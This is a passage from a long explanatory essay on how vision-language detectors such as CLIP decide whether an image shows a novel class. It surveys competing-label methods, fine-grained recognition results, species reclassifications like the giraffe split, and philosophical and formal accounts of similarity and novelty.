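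S = Σ_known exp(s_i / τ) / (Σ_known exp(s_i / τ) + Σ_competing exp(s_j / τ))

Adding up the known names means that confusion between "husky" and "malamute" no longer lowers the score if both are known.

The next table uses the same Great Dane, with a similarity of 0.12 to "teapot" and 0.33 to "Great Dane". Each row has one competing name.

| Known names | Competing name | Share for known names | Verdict |
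|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | Teapot | Above 0.99 | Dog (right) |
| Dog, cat | Great Dane | 0.007 | Novel (wrong) |
| Husky, beagle | Teapot | Above 0.99 | Husky (wrong) |
| Husky, beagle | Great Dane | Below 0.001 | Novel (right) |

The competing names have to suit the granularity of the known ones. A breed name is useful when the known classes are other breeds, but harmful when the known class is "dog".

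NegLabel takes its candidates from WordNet's nouns and adjectives and keeps those furthest in meaning from the known names, as measured by CLIP. It ranks each candidate by the 5th percentile of its distances to the known names, which is close to the smallest distance but less affected by a single unusual name. This rule will tend to exclude "Great Dane" whether the list says "dog" or "husky, beagle". The exclusion helps when the list says "dog", because a Great Dane then belongs to a known class, but it hurts when the list says "husky, beagle", because a Great Dane is then novel.

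In tests with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, competing names did help more with far novelty. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) introduced their own method in *NegRefine* and compared several detectors on the same version of CLIP. They chose test sets with little contamination after finding known classes in 26% of the pictures they checked from SUN, a collection of scenes that earlier studies had counted as novel. The table gives AUROC.

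| Detector | iNaturalist plants | OpenImage-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 94.6% | 92.0% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 99.5% | 93.7% | 77.3% |
| NegRefine | 99.6% | 95.0% | 81.9% |

NegLabel removed most of the remaining errors on plants but gained only three points on NINCO, whose classes are closer to the known ones.

WordNet's names can also make detection worse. De la Jara and colleagues found that, compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered the false acceptance rate by 13 points on ImageNet-1K but raised it by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 38 points on handwritten digits. The known classes differed greatly between these tests, yet about 90% of the competing names NegLabel selected were the same each time.

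Miller and colleagues report that adding more and more classes to the list worsened both recognition and the handling of unlisted objects. Each added name is another chance for a picture of a known class to match the wrong name. Jiang and colleagues limit this risk by splitting the competing names into groups and averaging the scores from each group.

### When a competing name belongs to a known class

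The mistake in the table's second row, where a kind of dog competes with "dog", also happens in practice. Ansari and colleagues show a picture from ImageNet's "daisy" class with a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the competing name "blue-eyed african daisy". At τ = 0.01, the competing name counts about 18 times (e^2.9) as much as the correct one, so the detector flags the daisy as novel. They note that CLIP tends to give specific names higher similarities than general ones, which makes subtypes especially damaging competitors.

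WordNet could in principle identify these subtypes, but it places "african daisy" and "daisy" at the same level. NegRefine therefore finds the ten known names most similar to each competing name and asks a language model whether the competing name is a subcategory of any of them. It also removes proper nouns, because one beach picture matched "costa rica" better than "beach".

The subcategory check removed 307 names, or 3.6% of the total, and lowered the average false acceptance rate from 31.7% to 30.8%. This is a small gain, but the check removed few names. The removed names include "tandoor", as a kind of stove, and "calendula", as a kind of daisy. Calendulas belong to the daisy family, but many gardeners call them marigolds. The language model's removal of the name treats ImageNet's "daisy" as broad enough to include them.

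Some competing names correctly describe another part of the picture. A picture of a bee on a flower had a similarity of 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower", so an earlier detector flagged it as new. NegRefine also scores the combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower", which reached 0.344. The higher score suggests that both are present, so NegRefine raises the picture's score for being known. This matches NINCO's rule for mixed pictures.

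Specific names can also help recognition when they are used for known classes. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that CLIP labelled most pictures in ImageNet's "balloon" class as airships, and that using the narrower name "hot-air balloon" often fixed the error. *CHiLS* (2023) generalizes this by replacing each known name with a list of subtypes, having CLIP choose among them and converting the answer back to the broader class. A detector is more likely to accept a picture of a Great Dane if "Great Dane" is listed as a subtype of "dog", but will flag the picture if that name is listed as a competitor to "dog".

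*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that CLIP also recognised moderately specific classes better than broad ones, and attributed this largely to web captions, which use specific names more often. If a label set includes both "animal" and "beagle", CLIP may therefore favour "beagle" for reasons unrelated to the picture.

### Asking a language model for competitors

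A language model can suggest competing names that suit the known list. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wrote a different request for each level of novelty:

- For far novelty, the model summarises the known classes as broad categories, then names things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them.
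- For near novelty, it names lookalikes of each known class from different domains.
- For fine-grained novelty, it names other members of the same category, such as bird species missing from the list.

Their score is the highest softmax value among the known names minus a quarter of the highest value among the competitors. A competitor can help even if it is the wrong name for the image. In one test, pictures of steam locomotives matched "submarine" better than any known class, which was enough to flag them.

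Choosing the request requires knowing in advance how close the novel classes will be to the known ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a minor limitation, because the far-novelty request still beat MCM in most of their tests. The limitation matters more for the Great Dane, because asking for other dog breeds is right if the known classes are breeds and wrong if the known class is "dog".

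To test fine-grained novelty, the researchers randomly split the classes in each of four datasets in half and treated one half as novel. The language model, GPT-3.5, suggested 500 competitors for each dataset. The last column shows the results when the researchers supplied the true names of the novel classes, which a real user would not have.

| Known and novel classes | MCM | Highest similarity | Suggested competitors | True novel names |
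|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 67.5% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| Car models | 68.7% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Dishes | 91.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Pet breeds | 84.9% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% |
| Average | 78.2% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 89.6% |

The suggested names improved on MCM but were no better on average than the highest similarity, which needs no competitors. The true names helped much more, so part of the difficulty is finding the right competitors. But even with the true names, the detector misranked almost one in five pairs of known and novel birds. Better wording from the user could fix those errors only if it helped CLIP tell the species apart.

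Near novelty was far easier to detect when it did not involve sibling species. Ming and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classes against 20 similar ones, such as dogs against wolves, and MCM reached an AUROC of 98.7%. A good result on "near" novelty may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method handles species or breeds.

### Can multimodal language models do better?

A user can ask a multimodal language model whether an object in a picture belongs to any class on a list. *Reflexive Guidance* (2024) asked several of these models to give a confidence value for each class. GPT-4o reached an AUROC between 96.6% and 99.5% across the test sets, but only 66% of its answers to 40,568 queries were valid. The models also tended to give one class a confidence of 100 and the rest 0, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

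*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses multimodal models to improve on the competing names of Cao and colleagues. Both methods scored above 99.5% when the known classes were dishes and the novel ones were unrelated pictures. This test is too easy to show whether the new method would help with a dish that isn't among the known classes.

Tests of ordinary recognition give a better idea of how hard fine-grained novelty will be, because a model that confuses two species will have trouble detecting that only one is on the list of known species. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such tests in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*. They gave InternVL3, an open model from 2025, multiple-choice questions about birds at different levels of the biological hierarchy. It was right 99.8% of the time when choosing between taxonomic classes such as birds and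 insects, 90.8% when choosing between genera and 61.2% when choosing between species of the same genus. On yes-or-no questions about species, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This is a clear improvement on earlier models, though the tests differ. In *Finer* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 named the broadest category correctly for 98% of iNaturalist pictures but the most specific for less than 2%. It had to produce the name itself, which is much harder than choosing from a few options.

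Some of the errors occur because the model does not reliably connect its picture features to class names, even when those features distinguish the classes. Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on LLaVA's picture features to identify aircraft in satellite images, and it was right 95% of the time. LLaVA itself was right only 60% of the time on multiple-choice questions about the same kind of pictures. Adding the correct name to a list may do little to help such a model.

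*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested whether models could name a plant or animal correctly at all six levels of a hierarchy. The researchers trained the models on half the classes, using one picture per class, and kept the other half as novel. After ordinary training, a LLaVA model with four billion parameters named the whole path correctly for 5.8% of pictures of the trained classes and 6.1% of pictures of the novel ones. Leaving classes out of this training made almost no difference, probably because one picture taught the model little and its earlier pretraining covered both halves. The models were small, so these low scores are a poor guide to what the largest models can do. But the similar scores show that a class counted as novel only because it was missing from the last stage of training can be about as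 easy for a model to name as a trained one.

### When pretraining included the novel class

Pretraining on a novel class can make that class easier or harder to detect. It helps when a detector uses competing names, because CLIP can recognise a Great Dane by name only if it has learned what one looks like. It can hurt when the detector relies on a classifier trained on CLIP's features without names. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) found that detection in this setting was less reliable for classes that were in the pretraining data. The paper's explanation is that CLIP spreads these classes widely through its feature space, so some of their pictures fall inside the regions that the classifier assigns to known classes.

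The overlap also makes test results harder to interpret. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that a detector may identify a supposedly unknown class from memory, and recommends testing on specialised pictures such as tissue samples and satellite images. Lang and colleagues avoided a similar overlap by training their bird and insect networks from scratch, but networks trained this way lack the broad knowledge that makes CLIP useful.

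*ICONIC-444* (2026) instead tests CLIP on industrial images that its pretraining barely covers. On a deliberately simple task involving almonds, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones. CLIP was also worse at recognising the known classes. Even a perfect list of class names can give poor results if the model has not learned what those classes look like.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a model trained on pictures alone, did better than CLIP on fine-grained novelty. CLIP's training on captions may be part of the reason, even for ordinary pictures, because captions seldom mention small visual differences.

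### Does naming the classes settle what is new?

One view is that letting users list the classes at run time removes the problem of granularity. A user who writes "dog" wants all dogs accepted, and one who writes "husky, beagle" wants other breeds flagged. The definition used by Ming and colleagues supports this view. Being able to choose the classes is also an advantage over older classifiers, whose users had to accept the label set someone else had chosen for training.

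The opposing view is that the problem remains, because what counts as new now depends on how the classes are worded. A name does not specify exactly what it covers, as the calendula example shows. The competing names usually come from WordNet or a language model rather than from the user, and they carry over that source's way of dividing things into classes. Two users can therefore write the same list and get different results because their detectors use different competing names.

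The evidence supports the first view for clear cases and the second for borderline ones. "Dog" plainly includes Great Danes, so a detector that flags one as novel is making a mistake. A user could choose to include calendulas in "daisy" or leave them out, and writing only "daisy" doesn't specify which. Listing the subtypes to include and the close relatives to exclude would make the intended classes clearer, though the results for birds suggest that CLIP would still confuse many of them.

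Users can also define classes by example. *DeepTaxon* (2026) compares each picture with an index of labelled specimens and treats a species as new if it is missing from the index. It argues that multimodal models cannot memorise the appearance of tens of thousands of species or reliably produce their Latin names. Pictures avoid ambiguous wording, and an undescribed species has no name to put on a list. But someone still has to label the specimens, and if a biologist labels two similar moths as one species rather than two, the system will give a different answer about the next moth.

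## Does the world settle which classes are near?

Biologists sometimes change their minds about whether similar animals belong to one species or several. In August 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, divided the giraffe into four species. Until then it had recognised one species with nine subspecies. The animals themselves had not changed, but any label set that follows the IUCN's list now has four giraffe species instead of one.

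### Four species of giraffe

The four species are the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffe. According to *Effective conservation and management of giraffe require adopting recent advances*, the one-species view came mainly from studies of coat patterns and geographic range done about 60 years ago. An earlier IUCN assessment kept that view by "interim consensus" until specialists could review it. A task force weighed newer evidence from genetics, body shape and geography for IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025). Ara's *They discover that there are four different species of giraffes* describes the task force's method as a "traffic light system" that rates how distinct two groups are on each kind of evidence.

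The evidence comes from giraffes, but the task force still had to decide how different groups of giraffes must be to count as separate species. It expects to revise the classification as new evidence arrives. Other bodies have already adopted it. *Concerted Action for the Masai Giraffe* (2025), Ethiopia's proposal under a UN treaty on migratory animals (CMS), lists the four giraffes as separate species.

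Whether the ruling creates a new class for a giraffe classifier depends on what the classifier's labels mean. The table shows the effect for a photograph of a Masai giraffe.

| Label that covered the animal in training | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Giraffe" | Known | Known |
| *Giraffa camelopardalis*, the old name for all giraffes | Known | Novel if the label follows IUCN's new definition |
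| "Masai giraffe", as a subspecies | Known | Known, now as a species |

The second row is the difficult case because *Giraffa camelopardalis* now refers only to the northern giraffe. A network that learned the label from all kinds of giraffe will still apply it confidently to a Masai giraffe, which is correct under the old definition but not the new one. A label set therefore needs to record both the names and the edition of the classification it follows.

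Finer labels are easier to update after the change, because their users can map the old subspecies to the new species without retraining. The species is sometimes also more certain than the subspecies. In the earlier IUCN assessment, it was unclear which of two subspecies some giraffes in Botswana, Zimbabwe, Namibia and Zambia belonged to. Both subspecies are now part of the southern giraffe, so the species of those animals is clear even if their subspecies is still in doubt.

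### The Tapanuli orangutan

In 2017, biologists named a third species of orangutan, *Pongo tapanuliensis*, from the Batang Toru forest on Sumatra. *Morphometric, behavioral, and genomic evidence for a new orangutan species* (2017) used 37 orangutan genomes to estimate when the populations separated. The deepest split, about 3.38 million years ago, was between the Batang Toru orangutans and those north of Lake Toba, also on Sumatra. The two species already recognised, the Bornean and the Sumatran, separated only about 674,000 years ago.

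The old label "Sumatran orangutan" covered two populations whose split was about five times as old as the one between the two then recognised species. People still had to decide that the Batang Toru animals deserved a species name, but the estimated age of the split is right or wrong whatever anyone calls them. If nearness means shared ancestry, a designer who graded novelty by the old labels would have placed the Batang Toru orangutans too close to other Sumatran ones.

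### Subspecies and dog breeds

The lines between subspecies are looser than those between species. Under one old rule of thumb, a population counts as a subspecies if biologists can tell about 75% of its members from nearly all the members of a neighbouring population. Up to a quarter of the animals may then look like their neighbours, so even a perfect classifier could not assign all of them to the right subspecies from photographs. The 75% threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would leave fewer subspecies.

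Kennel clubs decide which dogs form a breed, usually on the basis of a written description of the ideal dog, several generations of pedigree records and an organised group of breeders. They can also change these decisions. The American Kennel Club registered small terriers with upright ears and with folded ears as Norwich terriers until 1979, when it made the folded-ear dogs a separate breed, the Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-1K has a class for each breed, but a list based on the club's breeds in 1978 would have had only one class for both.

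Kennel clubs can also classify the same dogs differently at the same time. The American club registers four kinds of Belgian shepherd as separate breeds, while the Fédération Cynologique Internationale, an international federation of kennel clubs, treats them as varieties of one breed. ImageNet-1K includes two of the four, the Groenendael and the Malinois, but not the Tervuren. A Tervuren is therefore an unseen breed under the American rules, but under the international rules it belongs to a breed that ImageNet-1K already includes as two separate classes.

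A dog's folded ears are visible whatever a kennel club decides. But recognition can make a breed more distinct, because breeders then mate registered dogs with each other and select puppies that fit the written description. A class that began as a club's decision can therefore become easier to distinguish in photographs.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Some classes may be near each other regardless of how people group things. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe published a proof that counting the properties two things share, an apparently neutral test of nearness, fails if every possible property counts equally. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because under equal counting an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

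The proof treats each property as the group of things that have it. A husky, a beagle and a teapot can form eight groups, including the empty one.

| Group | Contains husky and beagle | Contains husky and teapot | Contains beagle and teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| Husky | No | No | No |
| Beagle | No | No | No |
| Teapot | No | No | No |
| Husky, beagle | Yes | No | No |
| Husky, teapot | No | Yes | No |
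| Beagle, teapot | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every pair shares exactly two groups. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) groups, because a group that contains the pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things. "Dogs" and "the husky and the teapot" each count as one group, although "dogs" is more familiar.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson turns the count into a degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Two groups contain both the husky and the beagle, and each dog is in two more groups without the other. Their resemblance is therefore 2/6, or one third, and every other pair gets the same result. Blumson calls this conclusion absurd and looks for the assumption that leads to it.

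Denying that every group corresponds to a real property doesn't necessarily make some pairs more alike than others. Removing the properties that nothing has removes only the empty group, and every pair still has a resemblance of one third. Keeping only the most specific properties, which here are the groups with one member, gives every pair a resemblance of zero because no two things share a property. Blumson argues that some influential philosophical theories of properties have the same problem, and prefers to keep all the properties but give more weight to natural or important ones.

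In the next table, one group gets a weight of 5 and the others keep a weight of 1.

| Group with extra weight | Husky and beagle | Husky and teapot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Husky and beagle ("dogs") | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Husky and teapot ("things in the kitchen") | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The weights now determine which pair is nearer. A trained network also weights properties, and its weighting depends partly on the labels it learned from. The theorem proves that there must be weights of some kind, but it gives no reason to weight kitchens as heavily as dogs.

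### Goodman and Quine on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), and doubted that weighting the properties could save the idea of overall similarity. He wrote that the importance of a property varies "with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, so each will pick out different bags as alike.

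In another of his examples, one glass contains water, a second contains hydrochloric acid, and a third contains water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but for someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike. A detector that graded novelty by appearance would put the acid close to the water.

Goodman also argued that the word "similar" adds little once we specify how two things are similar. Saying that two dogs are similar in having curled tails just means that both have curled tails. Test designers can therefore describe a test more clearly as "novel species from a known genus" than as "near novelty", which doesn't specify the property they used.

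He accepted that laboratory measurements of how people compare colours or sounds can give a standard measure of similarity, if different methods agree. But he thought such results "create rather than reflect" the measure. The same could be said of distances between CLIP features.

The philosopher W. V. Quine was more hopeful. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*, he argued that learning requires an innate sense of which things are alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without this innate sense, he wrote, all stimuli would be "equally alike and equally different". This is very close to Watanabe's result, but Quine also asked why the innate sense works.

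His answer, in a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), is natural selection, which favored animals whose sense of similarity fitted the regularities of nature because they made better predictions. People revise their standards of similarity as they grow up, and science eventually replaces these with standards that depend less on how things seem to an observer. A child may group a whale with fish because of its shape, and later with mammals because of how it breathes and feeds its young. Both groupings involve giving some properties more weight than others, but the later one lets the child predict more about the whale's body.

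Prediction also matters in Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats as the same type of problem as the ugly duckling. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so past observations fit both words equally well. People still expect the next emerald to be green. Logic alone doesn't justify this preference, but few people would conclude that "grue" is as good a category as "green" for a jeweller.

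### Kinds that support predictions

Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a grouping that follows real divisions in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "dog" with "round and green things". Someone who learns that an unseen animal is a dog can predict its diet, rough lifespan and many features of its anatomy, but someone who learns that an unseen thing is round and green can predict little else about it.

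The philosopher Richard Boyd explained the difference using clusters of properties that some process keeps together. For dogs, the processes include inheritance and interbreeding. No single property has to be present in every member, so a dog that can't bark is still a dog. This suggests that it's better to give more weight to properties that help predict many others than to count all properties equally. "Is a dog" would then count for much more than "in my kitchen".

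Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say that Boyd's theory is becoming the standard view, but object that it neglects many kinds that scientists use. The theory also fits some parts of a label set better than others. A tabby cat belongs to a population whose members inherit their features, whereas a computer keyboard gets its features from designers who could change them next year.

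Clusters don't determine how specific labels should be either. Huskies share properties that beagles lack, all dogs share properties that cats lack, and mammals share properties that birds lack. Each of these groups is a cluster, so Boyd's account supports "husky", "dog" and "mammal" as classes. An engineer can use the account to reject "husky or teapot", but not to decide whether to train on breeds or on dogs.

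### A preferred level of detail

Psychologists have found some evidence for a preferred level. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Eleanor Rosch and colleagues asked people to list the attributes of categories at three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". People listed few attributes for furniture, many for chairs, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. They also tended to use the middle-level name for objects in pictures. Rosch and colleagues called this the basic level and argued that it gives the most information for the least effort, because the attributes of real objects tend to occur together.

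This supports Boyd's picture, since the researchers could not have found a basic level if every grouping were equally informative. It also offers a reason to treat "dog" as the default class and breeds as refinements. But the level depends partly on the person. Rosch and colleagues expected the basic level for living things to be groups such as "maple" and "trout", but their American participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor (1991) later found that experts on dogs or birds often used narrower names in their own field. A breed judge and a child can therefore have different basic levels for the same dog, even though its attributes are the same.

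### Shared ancestry

How living things are related doesn't depend on any observer. All giraffes have a more recent common ancestor with each other than with any orangutan. Biologists can get such relationships wrong, as they did with the Batang Toru orangutans, which is a good sign that they aren't simply choosing the answer.

Biologists do choose the rank they give a group of animals. The group's history doesn't determine whether it is a genus or a family, and ranks can change, as they did when the ruling on giraffes turned subspecies into species. Hop distance counts these ranks, so it mixes relationships that biologists discover with levels that they assign. The age of the last common ancestor would be a measure of nearness that depends less on convention, but it is harder to estimate. Family trees also branch less cleanly at the smallest scale, because populations interbreed. Breeders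 have crossed dogs so often that the history of breeds looks more like a network than a tree.

Even an accurate family tree may be the wrong measure of nearness for photographs. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but they look much more like lizards. A detector trained on lizards and sparrows will probably place a crocodile closer to the lizards, although by ancestry it is closer to the sparrows. Both kinds of nearness are real, so the test's designer has to choose which one to use.

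### Do separately trained networks agree?

If networks with different designs and training data all put the same pictures close together, that would suggest that something outside the networks determines which pictures are near. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the view that images and text are projections of one underlying world, and that better models come closer to that world's statistical structure. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision and language models tend to represent things more alike. *Representing Beauty* (2025) quotes their stronger claim that "there is indeed an endpoint to this convergence".

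Much depends on how researchers measure agreement. In this invented example, two networks give different distances from a picture of a husky.

| Other picture | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf | 2 | 2 |
| Teapot | 3 | 30 |

The two nearest neighbours are the same in all the networks, but the distance to the teapot differs by a factor of ten. Agreement would therefore be perfect on a measure of neighbour overlap but not on one based on all the distances. If networks converge only on neighbours, they can support the claim that a malamute is nearer to a husky than a teapot is, but not a common scale of novelty.

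*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative in which only local neighbourhoods converge. The argument relies on calibration, which corrects similarity scores for agreement that could arise by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain that after calibration, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, while growth in centred kernel alignment, a more global measure, largely disappears. But they show that calibration can itself remove this growth when it is applied to the best match among many pairs of layers, which is the score researchers often report. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

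*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a conclusion between the two. It finds that the match between networks' representations extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall structure of relations, but weakens substantially as the test requires distances to match more closely. So far, the representations seem to match better on which things are near each other than on the exact distances between them.

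Models can also agree for reasons other than the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so much of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to this design and to shared statistics in the data. A defender of Huh and colleagues could accept the point about data, because the statistics of text and photographs partly reflect the world. But they also reflect what people photograph and which words they use in captions, and networks trained on the same internet will learn the same patterns.

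*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. It suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. This reading still casts doubt on the idea that which classes are near is peculiar to each network. But it wouldn't help the thirsty person in Goodman's example choose a glass, because all the networks might place the acid near water.

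### Novelty relative to a task

Two formal theories from machine learning state exactly what a definition of novelty has to include. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start from a task T, a record E of the states of the world that a system has experienced, and a function D_T that measures how dissimilar two states are for that task. A new state w′ is novel in the world if

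min over w in E of D_T(w, w′) > δ

where δ is a threshold. Two states can differ and still have a dissimilarity of zero, if the difference doesn't matter to the task. For the task of separating dogs from cats, the dissimilarity between a basenji and a beagle can be zero. For naming breeds it has to be above the threshold. Boult and colleagues write that there are infinitely many such theories of novelty for any given task, one for each choice of functions and thresholds.

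The framework also distinguishes between what is new in the world, what is new in the system's observations, and what the system flags as new. Several earlier examples fit these categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible novelty | New in the world, but not in what the system observes | A viola that looks the same as a violin |
| Faux novelty | Not new in the world, but new in the observations or flagged by the system | A zoomed-in ostrich that a detector flags |
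| Ignored novelty | New in the world or the observations, but not flagged | A fur seal that a detector accepts as a sea lion |

The fur seal belongs in the table only under a dissimilarity function that separates it from sea lions, as NINCO's labels do.

Boult and colleagues tried out the framework on CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. They warn that the plain distance between two versions of the simulation depends on the units. Suppose one version has a pole 0.5 metres longer than usual, and another has a cart 2 kilograms heavier. With length in metres, the differences are 0.5 and 2, so the heavier cart is the bigger novelty. Switching to centimetres changes the 0.5 to 50, which makes the longer pole the bigger novelty.

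Their alternative is to take a program that plays optimally in the familiar world, have it predict the results of its actions in the new one, and average the squared errors. The more a difference between the worlds affects the cart and pole, the more it counts. The measure isn't symmetrical, because the predictions are based on only one of the two worlds. When no optimal program is available, the result also depends on which program the researchers use as a reference.

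A change could be novel by this measure without harming performance. Changing the strength of the push made predictions worse but, within reasonable limits, did not affect how well the program balanced the pole. A steady sideways force made predictions worse and also caused failures. Boult and colleagues therefore add a separate quantity, regret, which is the extra loss from the program's actions compared with the best possible ones. In CartPole, people choose the task and the measure, and the simulated physics then determines which changes are large.

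### Novelty relative to coordinates

Other detectors avoid choosing a task by flagging whatever is improbable. A common version estimates probability density (probability per unit of whatever the data measure) and flags inputs where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even a perfect estimate does not define novelty, because density depends on how the data are described.

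If a reversible function f turns a measurement x into a new one, the density changes by

new density = old density / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is how fast f changes at x. For example, suppose a factory makes square tiles with widths spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. The density in width is 0.5 everywhere. The table shows what happens when an inspector records the area instead, or the number of tiles that fit in one centimetre.

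| Measurement | Density for a 1 cm tile | Density for a 3 cm tile | Least typical tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.08 | Large ones |
| Tiles per centimetre | 0.50 | 4.50 | Small ones |

All three measurements contain the same information, since any one of them determines the other two. Yet large tiles are the most unusual by one measurement and the least unusual by another.

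Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a reversible change of description can make the density at every point equal to any chosen positive score that stays above some minimum. An adversary could thus rank the inputs in any order. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of description can swap the densities of a typical point and an unusual one without altering the overall distribution.

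A less contrived example is a picture made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. Most people would call the white pixels unusual. But Le Lan and Dinh chose the white pixels from a very narrow range of colours, so their density is as high as that of the black ones. Density-based methods flag a particular shade of dark grey instead.

These results depend on the principle that, with unlimited data, a reversible change of description should not alter which inputs are anomalies. Someone could reject this principle and say that the description is part of the definition of an anomaly, so "unusual in area" and "unusual in width" are different questions. Le Lan and Dinh would then ask for a reason to prefer one description, and they note that researchers seldom give one for using pixels.

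One remedy is to compare the density of the familiar data with the density of a background source of possible anomalies. A change of description divides both densities by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same. The designer then has to specify the background. If faulty machines tend to produce large tiles, large tiles are more suspicious whether the inspector records width or area, and the order is reversed if the machines tend to produce small ones.

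Labels raise a related problem even without measurements. Le Lan and Dinh point out that arbitrary categories can determine whether similar inputs count as identical or distinct, which changes the probabilities of those inputs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 animal photographs show dogs, and five of those show basenjis. The next basenji's class has a probability of 50% if the label is "dog" and 0.5% if it is "basenji".

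### Three claims about choice

People who discuss these arguments often combine three claims. The first is that people choose the labels. The second is that nearness depends on which properties someone counts and how much weight each gets. The third, and strongest, is that any choice is as good as any other. The table shows how each argument bears on these claims.

| Argument | People choose the labels | Nearness depends on chosen properties | Any choice is as good as another |
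|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings on giraffes and breeds | Supports | Supports weakly | No support |
| Ugly duckling theorem | No bearing | Supports | Supports only if logic alone may rank properties |
| Goodman's baggage and glasses | No bearing | Supports | Opposes, once the purpose is clear |
| Boyd's clusters | Compatible | Compatible | Opposes |
| Basic-level categories | Compatible | Supports, since experts differ | Opposes |
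| Common descent | Supports for ranks | Compatible, since descent is one measure among several | Opposes |
| Agreement between networks | No bearing | Unsettled | Opposes weakly |
| Boult and colleagues | Compatible | Supports | Opposes, once the task is fixed |
| Le Lan and Dinh | Supports weakly | Supports | No support without further assumptions |

A measure can depend on a choice and still be better or worse than others, so the third claim does not follow from the second, even though both imply that there is no single correct measure. Goodman's thirsty person chooses to compare liquids by whether they are safe to drink, and chemistry then determines that the acid is the odd one out. Comparing them by colour would be a serious mistake for that purpose, even though colour is a real property.

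Test results can also show that one choice is better. McCarthy and colleagues, for instance, detected new activities better with most hierarchies built from sensor data than with one built from WordNet. If every choice were equally good, such differences should not keep appearing. But which choice is better still depends on the goal. The goal in that case was to detect activities from body movements, and a hierarchy that works badly for that may work well for organising a library.

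Several classifications can serve the same purpose about equally well. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* reports that giraffe classifications had between eight and eleven subspecies before the 2025 ruling. A conservation agency that wants to protect distinct populations has good reason to reject a scheme that sorts giraffes by height, but it may have much less reason to prefer nine subspecies to ten. In that case, it has to pick one and tell everyone which it picked.
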